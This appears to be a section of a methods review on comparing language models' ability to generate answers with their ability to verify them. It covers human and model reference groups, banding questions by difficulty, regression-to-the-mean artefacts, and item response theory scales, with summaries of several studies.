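Even with perfect matching, a difference in scores could have two other explanations. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, pointed out that one group may be more familiar with a task or its materials, and that a difference in the ability under study may come from some broader or narrower ability. Both problems arise with language models. A model may have been trained extensively to write answers but very little to choose from a numbered list. If the candidate answers are long, a poor checking score may reflect trouble with long texts.

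Vision researchers get around the problem in another way, by varying a task's difficulty in measured steps and comparing performance at each step. *Windows to the soul* (Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues, 2013) describes such tasks. In one, people look for a shape made of short separate lines, and the experimenter tilts the lines more and more until the shape can no longer be seen. This gives a curve for each group instead of one score, so the comparison depends less on the researcher's choice of difficulty level. The equivalent for verification would be to make the wrong answers more plausible step by step.

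All these methods except simulation require testing many people. Having a language model estimate each item's properties would be cheaper, but so far this doesn't work. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two school exercises better separates strong students from weak ones. Every model did worse than a coin flip, and the best, Qwen3-80B-Thinking, was right 46.9% of the time. The suggested explanation is that models treat harder items as better at separating students, even though an item that nearly everyone gets wrong separates hardly anyone.

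### People as the reference group

The best-known use of a human reference group in this area is *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues. They proposed that models acquire the ability to generate more effectively than the ability to understand, while for people generating is usually the harder of the two. Their formal hypothesis for a task t is:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

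Here g is performance at generation, u is performance at understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. Under the hypothesis, a person who generates as well as the model should understand noticeably better than it does. The model can still be better at checking than at solving, as long as its advantage is smaller than a comparable person's.

One of their two measures of understanding was picking the correct answer from a list, which is a form of verification. They counted a task as support if the model did at least as well as people at generation and worse at picking. They did not find people whose generation scores equalled the model's, but assumed that such people would pick even better than the people they tested.

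West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and inference, with 500 examples per task. Crowd workers judged whether each written answer was acceptable. In the picking test, models and workers had to find the dataset's reference answer among the options. At least one model fitted the pattern on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7. Those models are now several generations old, so the counts are of historical interest, but the design is still worth examining.

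The researchers also varied how hard the wrong options were. For XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries, an easy wrong option was the summary of a different article. To make a hard one, they replaced up to two names or similar details in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. GPT-4 picked the correct summary 100% of the time against easy options and 19% of the time against hard ones, while people scored consistently high on both. GPT-4's scores also fell on FaithDial, a set of dialogues based on documents, but by much less.

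Jiang and colleagues later found the opposite effect with easier options. West and colleagues add human scores, which show that people could still find the right answer among the hard options, so those options were not simply unfair or ambiguous.

The 19% figure is hard to interpret, though. It is below chance for a list of five or fewer options, which suggests that something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries. GPT-4 had written those summaries, while people had written the correct ones, so it may have favoured its own errors, as the models tested by Jin and colleagues did. In a separate comparison, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human reference answers, citing their length, elegance and detail. If GPT-4 has the same preference, it may also have chosen the more polished summary over the accurate one. Separating these explanations would require hard options written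 by people or another model.

### Pictures, and a baseline nobody measured

The image experiments include numerical human scores, which makes the effect of difficulty easier to see. Midjourney, an image generator, drew pictures from text prompts. OpenCLIP, a separate system that matches images to text, then chose which of two pictures fitted the prompt. In easy pairs the wrong picture came from a different prompt, while in hard pairs it came from the same prompt but contained a subtle mistake. The table gives the percentage scores for the largest version of OpenCLIP. People scored 100% on the easy pairs in all four sets of prompts.

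| Prompts | Midjourney, drawing | OpenCLIP, easy pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | OpenCLIP, overall | People, hard pairs | People, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0 | 100 | 63.5 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 99.7 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2 | 100 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 100 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 100 | 100 |

On DrawBench, picking scores 22 points higher than drawing, so verification looks like the stronger skill. Against a human baseline, however, picking looks weak, because OpenCLIP scores 15 points below people. Neither figure describes a single model, since one system drew the pictures and another judged them.

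The 15-point gap also depends on the mix of items, because the overall scores are plain averages of the easy and hard results. If West and colleagues had used only easy pairs on DrawBench, OpenCLIP would have matched people exactly. With only hard pairs, it would have been 31 points behind. Testing a reference group reveals this dependence but doesn't show which mix is right.

The drawing half of the comparison has no human score. West and colleagues considered it impractical to ask people for such detailed images, and assumed that an average person could not equal Midjourney's style. That is plausible, but the test measured whether a picture matched its prompt. An amateur's drawing of three blue cups on a table could have no style and still show the right number of cups. Midjourney failed more than a third of the DrawBench prompts, and it is not obvious that people with pencils and enough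 time would have done worse.

The language experiments have a human generation score, but it comes from the datasets' reference answers. The crowd workers who took the picking test did not write those answers, so the human baseline combines one group's writing with another group's judgement. The reference answers also served as the answer key for the picking test. When workers rejected a reference answer as unacceptable, this lowered the human generation score and may also have meant that the key was wrong.

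### When the reference group is near the ceiling

The Chapmans' method needs a reference group whose scores vary. People scored 100% on every easy picture pair and on the hard DrawBench pairs. Because these scores don't vary, they show only that people found the pairs easy. They can't be used to estimate reliability or to match the pairs with an equally sensitive drawing task.

Item selection helped put people near the top. West and colleagues kept a wrong picture only if three workers agreed about it, then measured human accuracy by comparing one worker's answer with the majority view of three others. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous pictures, but it also raises the human score by removing pictures on which people disagree. They did not remove pictures on which models disagreed. The samples were also small. DrawBench had only 42 hard pairs, so each pair was worth more than 2 percentage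 points.

Ceiling effects are also a problem for the generation task. Workers judged most of the written answers correct, whether they came from people or from GPT-4. If an acceptable-or-not rating puts nearly everyone near the top, it does little to distinguish good writers from excellent ones, while a list of hard options distinguishes test-takers well. By the Chapmans' argument, anyone weaker than the reference group at both tasks would then seem to have a special problem with picking the right option.

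That argument can't explain the whole pattern. A general weakness can make a model look slightly worse than people on one task and much worse on another, but it can't make the model better than people on either. West and colleagues reported models that were better than people at generating answers and worse at picking them. If both differences are real, the models had a different balance of abilities from people, however sensitive the tests were. The lead in generation is doubtful, because it rests on reference answers by unknown writers and on ratings near the ceiling. It would be more convincing if the same people had done both tasks, on items hard enough that they often failed at each.

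### Choosing whom to compare with

People may also be the wrong reference group, because what they find easy can be hard for models. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write under strict rules, such as producing a ten-word sentence with a given word in third place. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text followed the rules than at following them, the reverse of what they had found in open-ended writing. They suggested that precise rules make text easier to judge but much harder to write. So even in 2023, whether models were worse at checking than at generating depended on the kind of task.

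Human difficulty ratings often rank items in the wrong order for models, which weakens any match based on them. A model might score 95% on one test and 30% on another even though people average 60% on both. A researcher who matched these tests on human scores would still have the original problem, because the tests would not be equally difficult for the model.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related concern about using tests designed for people on models. It reports that models can correctly answer keystone questions without understanding the concept being tested, whereas a person would normally need that understanding to answer them. This is newer evidence that a model can have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison by West and colleagues, and there still seems to be no direct replication with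 current models and properly measured human generation.

The alternative is to use other models as the reference group. They are cheap to test, can attempt thousands of items, and are more likely to have difficulty with the same items as the model being tested. They also make it possible to calibrate problems that only a handful of specialists could solve. But if all current models are poor at rejecting plausible wrong answers, a new model with the same weakness will look normal. A human reference group would expose that weakness. The group of models also has to stay fixed, because replacing its older members with better verifiers would make every other model look worse at checking even though those models hadn't changed.

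## The view that comparisons belong within bands of difficulty

A reference group shows how hard a test is on average, but most tests mix easy and hard questions, and the generation–verification gap may differ between the two. In stratification, researchers account for this by measuring each question's difficulty, grouping questions of similar difficulty into bands, and comparing generation with verification within each band.

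Suppose a model has the scores below in both geography and mathematics, so that its gap is the same in each subject on questions of equal difficulty.

| Band | Generation | Verification | Gap | Share of geography test | Share of mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 80% | 20% |
| Hard | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 20% | 80% |

The average gap is 11 points in geography and 29 in mathematics, but within each band of difficulty the gap is the same in both subjects. The whole difference between the averages comes from the mix of questions. A researcher who wants one number per subject can give the two bands equal weight, which makes the gap 20 points in both.

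Researchers often choose the mix of easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues, for example, included only 600 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K among their mathematics questions, because the full set would have tilted the test towards easy questions. Using all 1,319 would probably have changed the study's mathematics averages somewhat.

### Three ways to measure difficulty

The most direct measure of a question's difficulty for a model is the model's pass rate on it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a study of when extra computation improves a model's answers, sampled 2,048 answers per question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by pass rate. These groups were better than human-assigned difficulty levels at predicting where extra computation would help.

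Bands based on a model's own pass rates work well for comparing that model across two domains. If the band covers pass rates of 40–60% in both domains, the model's generation scores are roughly equal by construction, so any sizeable difference between the generation-verification gaps must come from verification. These bands work less well for comparing models, because each model gets its own bands, and questions that are "medium" for a strong model may be "hard" for a weak one.

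Equal-sized groups can also be misleading. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B had a pass rate above 80% on 76.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If the full set were sorted into fifths by pass rate, three bands and most of a fourth would consist of questions above that 80% mark. The study instead used fixed limits, calling a question easy above 50%, medium from 10% to 50% and hard below 10%. Fixed limits matter even more when comparing domains, since the hardest fifth of an easy test may be easier than the easiest fifth of a hard one.

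Zhou and colleagues and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) used a second measure, the average pass rate over a pool of models. This gives every model the same bands. But a question can average 50% because every model solves it half the time, or because half the models always solve it and the other half never do, in which case it isn't of medium difficulty for any of them.

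Researchers can also use human labels, such as school grade, expert ratings or the number of steps in a solution. These are convenient and don't depend on which models are in the pool, but they often put questions in the wrong order for models. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. They compared sentences with one, two or three missing words, and mathematics questions that the exam's publisher had labelled medium or hard. The human testers did significantly worse as difficulty rose, while the models showed no clear decline. With only five testers and two or three levels of difficulty, this result is suggestive at best.

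In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory. They then checked how well human measures of difficulty reproduced that ranking, on a scale where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. The best result was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps scored 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, and answer length scored −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. A measure that works in one mathematics benchmark but fails in another is a poor basis for matching the difficulty of mathematics questions with that of questions in other domains.

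Most of these measures guess difficulty from features of the question. Measured human performance seems to be a better guide. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those on which all three were right. The pattern was less regular for smaller models. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores, but it compared scores across 19 whole tasks, so the result is little evidence about the order of difficulty of questions within a task.

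*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sorted 50 mathematical programming problems by how long people took to solve them. GPT-5.4's success fell steadily as human solving time rose, and a simple curve fitted the average results almost perfectly when the problems were grouped into four to six bands. The match for single problems must be looser, because averaging removes much of the scatter between them and the fit excluded any band in which the model solved nothing.

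Even a good measure of difficulty for humans can stop being useful for a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong, so a band of puzzles that people get wrong would be fairly easy for that model.

How hard people find an item may be an even worse guide to how hard it is for a model to verify. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies in which models graded short written answers. Agreement among human graders on a question did not reliably predict how well models agreed with them. Human graders may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while a model may misgrade an answer because of a child's spelling.

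All three measures need an answer key or human effort, so some researchers estimate difficulty without either. Zhou and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer each question eight times and measured how much its answers varied:

difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K

Here K is the number of answers sampled and pⱼ is the share of them that were answer j. The result is 0 if all eight agree, 1 if all eight differ, and a third if two answers come up four times each. The weakness is that a question counts as easy if the model always makes the same mistake on it. Still, the main trends held when Zhou and colleagues used this estimate instead of the pool average.

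*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* offers a different estimate of difficulty, the average score that a trained verifier gives the model's answers. This is reasonable for deciding how much computation to use. It would be a mistake in a study of the generation–verification gap, because the verifier's errors would affect which band a question falls into.

### How many bands

Narrow bands contain questions of more similar difficulty, but fewer of them. In the Project Euler study, dividing the problems into eight bands left at most seven in each, and the fit became visibly worse.

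The same problem affects much larger tests. Zhou and colleagues had 2,347 mathematics questions, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. When they divided the questions into ten equal ranges of pass rate, the 70% to 80% band held 181, 154 and 97 questions respectively. If each question has one result per task and the results disagree on a fifth of the questions, Kotawala's formula implies that 181 questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 points, and 97 questions a gap of about 12. Averaging many answers to each question makes smaller gaps detectable, but a gap that is clear in a full benchmark can easily be too small to detect in a single band.

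### What changes from band to band

The mathematics questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues came from eight benchmarks, ranging from school problems to olympiads. The knowledge questions were a tenth of MMLU-Pro, and the language questions came from three multiple-choice tests. All 15 models served as both generators and verifiers. One was GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and the rest had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each generator gave up to eight candidate answers per question, so a verifier could face as many as 120.

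Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions into four equal groups by average pass rate. As the questions got easier, verifiers accepted more of the correct answers, in all three domains and across model families. The true negative rate showed no clear trend, so a verifier doesn't necessarily reject more of the wrong answers when the questions are easier.

Zhou and colleagues propose that verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare results. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution because it didn't match. When the researchers had another model search GPT-4o's verdicts for such mistakes, it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard questions. That is a large share,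 but it leaves most of the rejections unexplained.

The true negative rate stays flat as questions get easier, possibly because two effects roughly cancel. Strong generators make few or no mistakes on easy questions, so the wrong answers in the easiest group come disproportionately from weak generators, whose mistakes verifiers catch more readily. This alone would make the true negative rate rise as questions get easier. But any given generator's errors may also become harder to catch on easy questions, which would offset the rise. Sorting by difficulty alone can't separate the two effects.

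The pattern also changed for the two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes, with both rates rising as questions got easier in all three domains. Two models from one family are limited evidence, but extended reasoning is now standard in leading models, so the flat line may be specific to an older kind of verifier.

### Keeping the questions the same for every generator

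Zhou and colleagues next asked whether the strength of the generator matters, which raises another matching problem. Some weak models never solved certain hard questions in 64 attempts, so their correct answers all come from easier questions, while a strong model's come from both easier and harder ones. A verifier would seem better at recognising the weak model's correct answers just because the questions were easier.

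To prevent this, they measured the true positive rate only on questions that every generator had answered correctly at least once, and the true negative rate only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. They then drew one suitable answer per question from each generator, so that all generators counted equally, and averaged the results of eight such draws.

On these matched questions, stronger generators made errors that were much harder to catch, while the true positive rate rose only slightly with the generator's strength. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of strength, because Qwen3-32B comes from the verifier's own family, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains when models checked a different family's answers. But the trend held for nearly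 all verifiers in all three domains, so shared family can't account for most of it.

Under this restriction, the two rates cover different questions. The true positive rate covers questions easy enough for the weakest generator to solve at least once, and the true negative rate covers questions hard enough for the strongest to miss at least once. Averaging the rates into a balanced accuracy would therefore mix easier questions with harder ones. Luck also affects which very hard questions are included, since a model with a true pass rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

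The generator still influences results within a band of difficulty. On the same 181 mathematics questions, with average pass rates of 70–80%, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead was 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. To compare domains within a band, a researcher would also need generators of similar strength in each domain.

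### Solving ability and checking ability

Models that solve more questions also tend to check answers better. Zhou and colleagues found a strong, nearly linear relationship across all the questions, as earlier studies had, but the relationship took different forms within individual difficulty bands.

On questions with average pass rates of 40–50%, better solvers were better verifiers throughout the range, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard questions, with pass rates of 10–30%, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, and in the other domains better solvers were barely better verifiers. On questions with pass rates of 80–90%, the relationship between solving and verifying was linear until a verifier could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that point, models with almost the same solving score differed widely in how well they verified.

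The appendix gives approximate figures for a few models in mathematics, from which the gaps below follow.

| Average pass rate of the questions | Model | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

Qwen3-32B seems to verify better than it generates in one band and worse in the next, so a single gap for both bands would mostly reflect how many questions came from each. Subtracting the 50-point chance level from balanced accuracy would make all three gaps zero or negative, as it did for the basketball scores earlier, but the gap would still fall by 15 points between the two bands.

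Zhou and colleagues suggest that no verifier solves the hardest questions well enough for extra ability to help. Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation. If the key is wrong, nearly every model will be marked wrong, so the question will fall in the hardest band, where a verifier that accepts a truly correct answer loses a point. A few such questions would lower the best verifiers' scores the most.

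The differences in correlation are less certain than the shapes of the curves. With only 15 models, a measured correlation of 0.85 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95, so it isn't clearly different from a correlation of 0.9.

On hard language questions, some verifiers scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen when a verifier solves the question itself and compares answers. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, since none matches its own, so its true positive rate is 0%. A wrong answer matches its choice half the time, so its true negative rate is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, wrong answers rarely coincide, and the same method would give 44%. Two domains can therefore show different gaps in the same difficulty band because their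 questions offer different numbers of options.

### Programs that almost work

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about difficulty. They studied "counterfeits", incorrect programs that pass a weak test of quality. In one benchmark, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of the detailed tests. In another, it had to finish without crashing or taking too long. They used five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem and dropped problems that had too few of either.

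Three of the four main models, including GPT-3.5, judged only about 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They accepted correct programs far more reliably than they rejected counterfeits. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly and did not show this bias.

Gu and colleagues sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by the judging model's own pass rate. Across three benchmarks, a model's accuracy at checking programs was largely unrelated to its pass rate, although they had expected models to check better on problems the models could solve. Accuracy at predicting a program's output and success at repairing a faulty program were only modestly related to pass rate.

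In one of their examples, the task was to check that every opening bracket has a corresponding closing bracket. GPT-3.5 approved a program that only counted the two kinds, which would also accept a closing bracket that comes first. Yet when GPT-3.5 wrote its own program for the same task, it took into account that the closing bracket must come after the opening one.

Much of the apparent contradiction with Zhou and colleagues may come from how Gu and colleagues measured accuracy and selected problems. Gu and colleagues report overall accuracy on sets that were half correct and half counterfeit, which is the same as balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Zhou and colleagues found that easier questions raise the true positive rate but leave the true negative rate unchanged. If models already accept most correct programs, the true positive rate has little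 room to rise, so the average hardly changes. The rule of five correct and five counterfeit programs also removed the problems that models nearly always or never solve, which narrows the range of difficulty and weakens any correlation with it.

The two studies disagree more plainly about generators. Gu and colleagues found that counterfeits from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones. The filter may explain this too, because weak models make more glaring errors and the filter removed many of those before any model was tested on them. Gu and colleagues' generators were also closer in strength, from about 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. Both studies can be right if strong models' advantage comes mainly from making fewer glaring errors.

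The labels are also imperfect. Gu and colleagues note that the problem descriptions in HumanEval, one of their benchmarks, are often so vague that a counterfeit is arguably correct. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the basic tests and at least 95% of the stricter ones. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4's much better score suggests that some failures were specific to weaker models.

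### When luck sorts the questions

Banding questions by a model's own pass rate can create a gap where none exists. A pass rate from a few samples is partly luck, so sorting by it groups together questions on which the model was unlucky.

Suppose a test has 1,600 questions, all equally hard, and the model's true pass rate on every one is 50%. Suppose also that a verifier scores 50% on every kind of question. A researcher draws four answers to each question and sorts the questions by how many answers are correct. By chance, about 100 questions will have no correct answers and about 400 will have one. These 500 questions go into the "hard" band, where the model's pass rate is 20%, or 400 correct answers out of 2,000.

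| Band | Questions | Pass rate in the first four answers | Apparent gap | Pass rate in fresh answers | Gap with fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" (0 or 1 correct) | 500 | 20% | +30 points | 50% | 0 |
| "Medium" (2 correct) | 600 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| "Easy" (3 or 4 correct) | 500 | 80% | −30 points | 50% | 0 |

The researcher would conclude, plausibly but wrongly in this case, that the model does better at checking than at solving on hard questions and worse on easy ones. If the model answers the questions again, it scores 50% in each band and the gaps disappear.

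This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. *Regressive research* describes the same error in psychology, where researchers selected participants after the fact using one measure and then drew conclusions from a second. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. When researchers group neurons by their initial activity, the least active ones seem to become more active after a treatment and the most active ones less active, even if the treatment does nothing.

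Regression to the mean also occurs with language models. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families on the same questions. Accuracy mostly rose in the second model on questions where it had been low in the first, and mostly fell where it had been high. Regression explains much of this pattern, but not why Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen 3 improved, since there is no reason for sampling luck to favour a subject in one family but not the other.

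Real questions differ in difficulty, which shrinks the false gap but doesn't remove it. If true pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, questions with at most one correct answer out of four have an average measured pass rate of 12.5% but an average true pass rate of 25%. This gives verification a false advantage of 12.5 points. With 64 answers per question and a band of questions with at most 16 correct, the error falls to about 1 point.

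The bands that Zhou and colleagues used are fairly safe because each question's average pass rate draws on 960 answers, so chance typically moves it by less than 2 percentage points. The danger is greatest in studies that draw only four or eight answers per question and use them twice.

Fresh answers solve the problem because the luck that put a question in its band does not affect the new score. A researcher with 64 answers per question can use 32 to choose the band and the other 32 to measure generation, then swap the halves and average the results so that all 64 count toward the score. Splitting the questions instead would not help, because both halves would still contain questions that were in the band by luck. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* split the questions within each band, choosing the best method on one half and testing it on the other, but this only prevents a method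 from winning by luck. A researcher can also sort each model's questions by the pass rates of the other models in the pool, whose lucky and unlucky answers are independent of its own.

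## The view that both tasks need one scale from item response theory

Questions with similar pass rates are roughly equally hard to solve, but their answers may still differ widely in how hard they are to check. Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong responses to estimate each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. On this view, researchers can tell whether checking is easier than solving only by putting both kinds of item on the same scale and subtracting one difficulty from the other.

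### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version is the Rasch model, the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are both measured in log-odds, so θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a correct response. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above.

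The same difference in ability can therefore produce different gaps in percentage points. The patients in the earlier memory example fell 25 points behind on a hard test and 9 on an easy one, but on the Rasch scale they are 1.1 units behind on both.

Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

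P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For someone one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% if a is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2. A very low value of a can be a sign of a faulty item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that many of the low-discrimination items in its data had the wrong answer in the key.

The three-parameter model adds a lower limit, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

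Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, describe c as the chance that someone answers correctly when the item is much too difficult for them. For a choice between two options, the natural value is 0.5. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 75% chance of answering correctly, instead of the 50% chance they would have if c were 0.

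### Entering each question twice

To compare solving with checking, a researcher can treat each question as two items. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a generation item with difficulty b(G), and choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is a verification item with difficulty b(V). The difference b(G) − b(V) measures how much easier the question is to check than to solve. A difference of 1 means that checking takes one unit less ability than solving, leaving guessing aside, while a difference of 0 means that checking is no easier, even if the raw scores differ widely.

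Suppose a model has the same ability in both tasks, and each question is equally hard to solve and to check. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the verification items have a 50% guessing floor.

| Ability minus difficulty | Generation | Verification | Gap, calculated before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 2 points |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| −3 | 5% | 52% | 48 points |

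Guessing produces the whole gap, which always equals half the distance between the generation score and 100%, so it grows as the questions get harder. The invented geography and mathematics scores in the previous section follow this rule (90% for generation and 95% for verification on easy questions, 30% and 65% on hard ones), so they are consistent with a model that has no special skill at checking.

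On the mathematics questions with average pass rates of 20–30% in the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and scored 70% on verification, as the rule predicts. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and also scored 70% on verification, below the 80% the rule predicts. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B was equally good at both tasks and Qwen3-32B was worse at verification, although both had higher raw scores on verification than on generation.

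The 50% floor is reasonable when the verifier has to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. With a single candidate answer, the chance of being right by luck depends on how readily the verifier accepts candidates. Gemma 7B, which accepted nearly every candidate in the experiment by Song and colleagues, would need a guessing floor near 1 for correct candidates and near 0 for wrong ones. A stricter model would need different values, but each item has a single c that applies to every test-taker.

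Making the model choose between two answers removes this problem, but it also hides any tendency to approve everything, which matters in practice. Researchers who present one candidate at a time could instead add a leniency parameter for each model. Correct and wrong candidates would probably also need separate difficulties, since Zhou and colleagues found that models accept correct answers less often on harder questions but don't consistently change how often they reject wrong ones.

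### One ability or two

The example assumed that a single ability covers both tasks. If every model's log-odds, after allowing for guessing, are 2 units higher on checking than on solving, the checking items may be 2 units easier, or the items may be equally hard and the models may have a separate checking ability that is 2 units higher. Both explanations predict the same responses because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty.

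Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. They fix the scale by pulling the mean of the models' abilities towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. This is harmless on a single scale, but if a researcher does it separately for solving and checking, the average model gets 0 on both, and the average gap between the two disappears whatever the data.

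*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fits one two-parameter model to questions about scientific knowledge and another to questions about reasoning, using answers from only three language models. The study uses the resulting abilities to predict success at scientific tasks, which doesn't require the two scales to share a zero. But because they don't share one, a language model that scored 0.8 for knowledge and 0.3 for reasoning would not necessarily be better at knowledge.

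Models can still be compared with each other wherever the zeros of the two scales lie, provided that a unit means the same on both. For example, if model A leads model B by 1 unit in solving and 2 units in checking, A is relatively strong at checking. This is similar to comparing a model with a reference group, with the other models in the fit serving as the group.

Separating ability from difficulty requires an assumption. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) applies the Rasch model to multiple-choice questions in several languages and assumes that each question is equally hard in all of them. Subtracting a model's log-odds in one language from its log-odds in another therefore cancels the difficulty, and the remainder is treated as the difference in the model's ability between the two languages. Making the same assumption for solving and checking would attribute the whole gap between them to ability,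 but the relative difficulty of the two tasks is what is in dispute.

Even translation may change more than this assumption allows. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports separate fits to 53 sets of results, covering mathematics questions in 11 languages and questions from six subject areas in seven languages. Discrimination hardly carried over from one language to another, and guessing carried over only partly. Moving from writing an answer to judging one is a bigger change than translation, so a unit of ability may well mean different things in the two tasks.

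### Linking the two scales

Test publishers have a similar problem when they put two versions of an exam on one scale. They can have the same people take both versions and assume that each person's ability stays the same. Or they can include some of the same items, called anchor items, in both versions and assume that the difficulty of those items stays the same.

Schladitz, Groß Ophoff and Wirtz (2017), in *Effects of different response formats in measuring Educational Research Literacy*, tested 600 university students using multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same questions. They put the two versions of each question in different booklets, so that nobody could remember a question from one version to the next, and linked the booklets with shared anchor items. Students usually rated the free-response items as harder, but their results showed no clear difference in difficulty.

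Language models can easily serve as common test-takers, since a model can do both tasks in separate sessions without remembering the first. But linking the scales this way assumes that solving and checking depend on the same ability. Anchor items avoid that assumption but are hard to find, because each one has to be equally difficult to solve and to check. Questions with only two possible answers may come close. For example, deciding whether 91 is a prime number takes about the same work as deciding whether "no" is the right answer to that question. A verifier that tends to approve any answer would still weaken the link between the scales.

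Item difficulties measured on people cannot replace difficulties measured on models. Säuberli and colleagues compared 18 language models' probabilities of answering correctly with those predicted for an average pupil by the three-parameter curves from a US national school assessment. The correlations were generally weak. Some correlations for fourth-grade history items were negative, meaning those models tended to be more confident on the questions that pupils found harder.

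Linking scales also requires items to work the same way for different groups of test-takers. An item shows differential item functioning when one of two equally able models is much more likely to get it right because of the group it belongs to. Researchers look for this by estimating item difficulties separately in each group and comparing them.

Verification items are likely to be harder for some models than for others of equal ability when the candidate answers come from the models under test. Jin and colleagues measured how lenient models are towards their own errors, and leniency of that size would make an item 0.8 to 2.1 units harder on the Rasch scale for the model that wrote the candidate answer than for other verifiers. Using candidates written by people or by models outside the test would avoid this particular problem.

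The check can also help show whether one ability is enough. Suppose one family of models is worse at checking than its solving would suggest. If a researcher fits both kinds of item with a single ability, that family will do better than the fit predicts on solving items and worse on checking items. A consistent pattern like this is evidence for two abilities. But the check cannot detect a difference between the tasks that is the same for every model.

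### What exams in two formats show

For decades, educational researchers have given people the same questions in written-answer and multiple-choice form. This is the closest human precedent for comparing generation with verification, though choosing an option is only one kind of verification.

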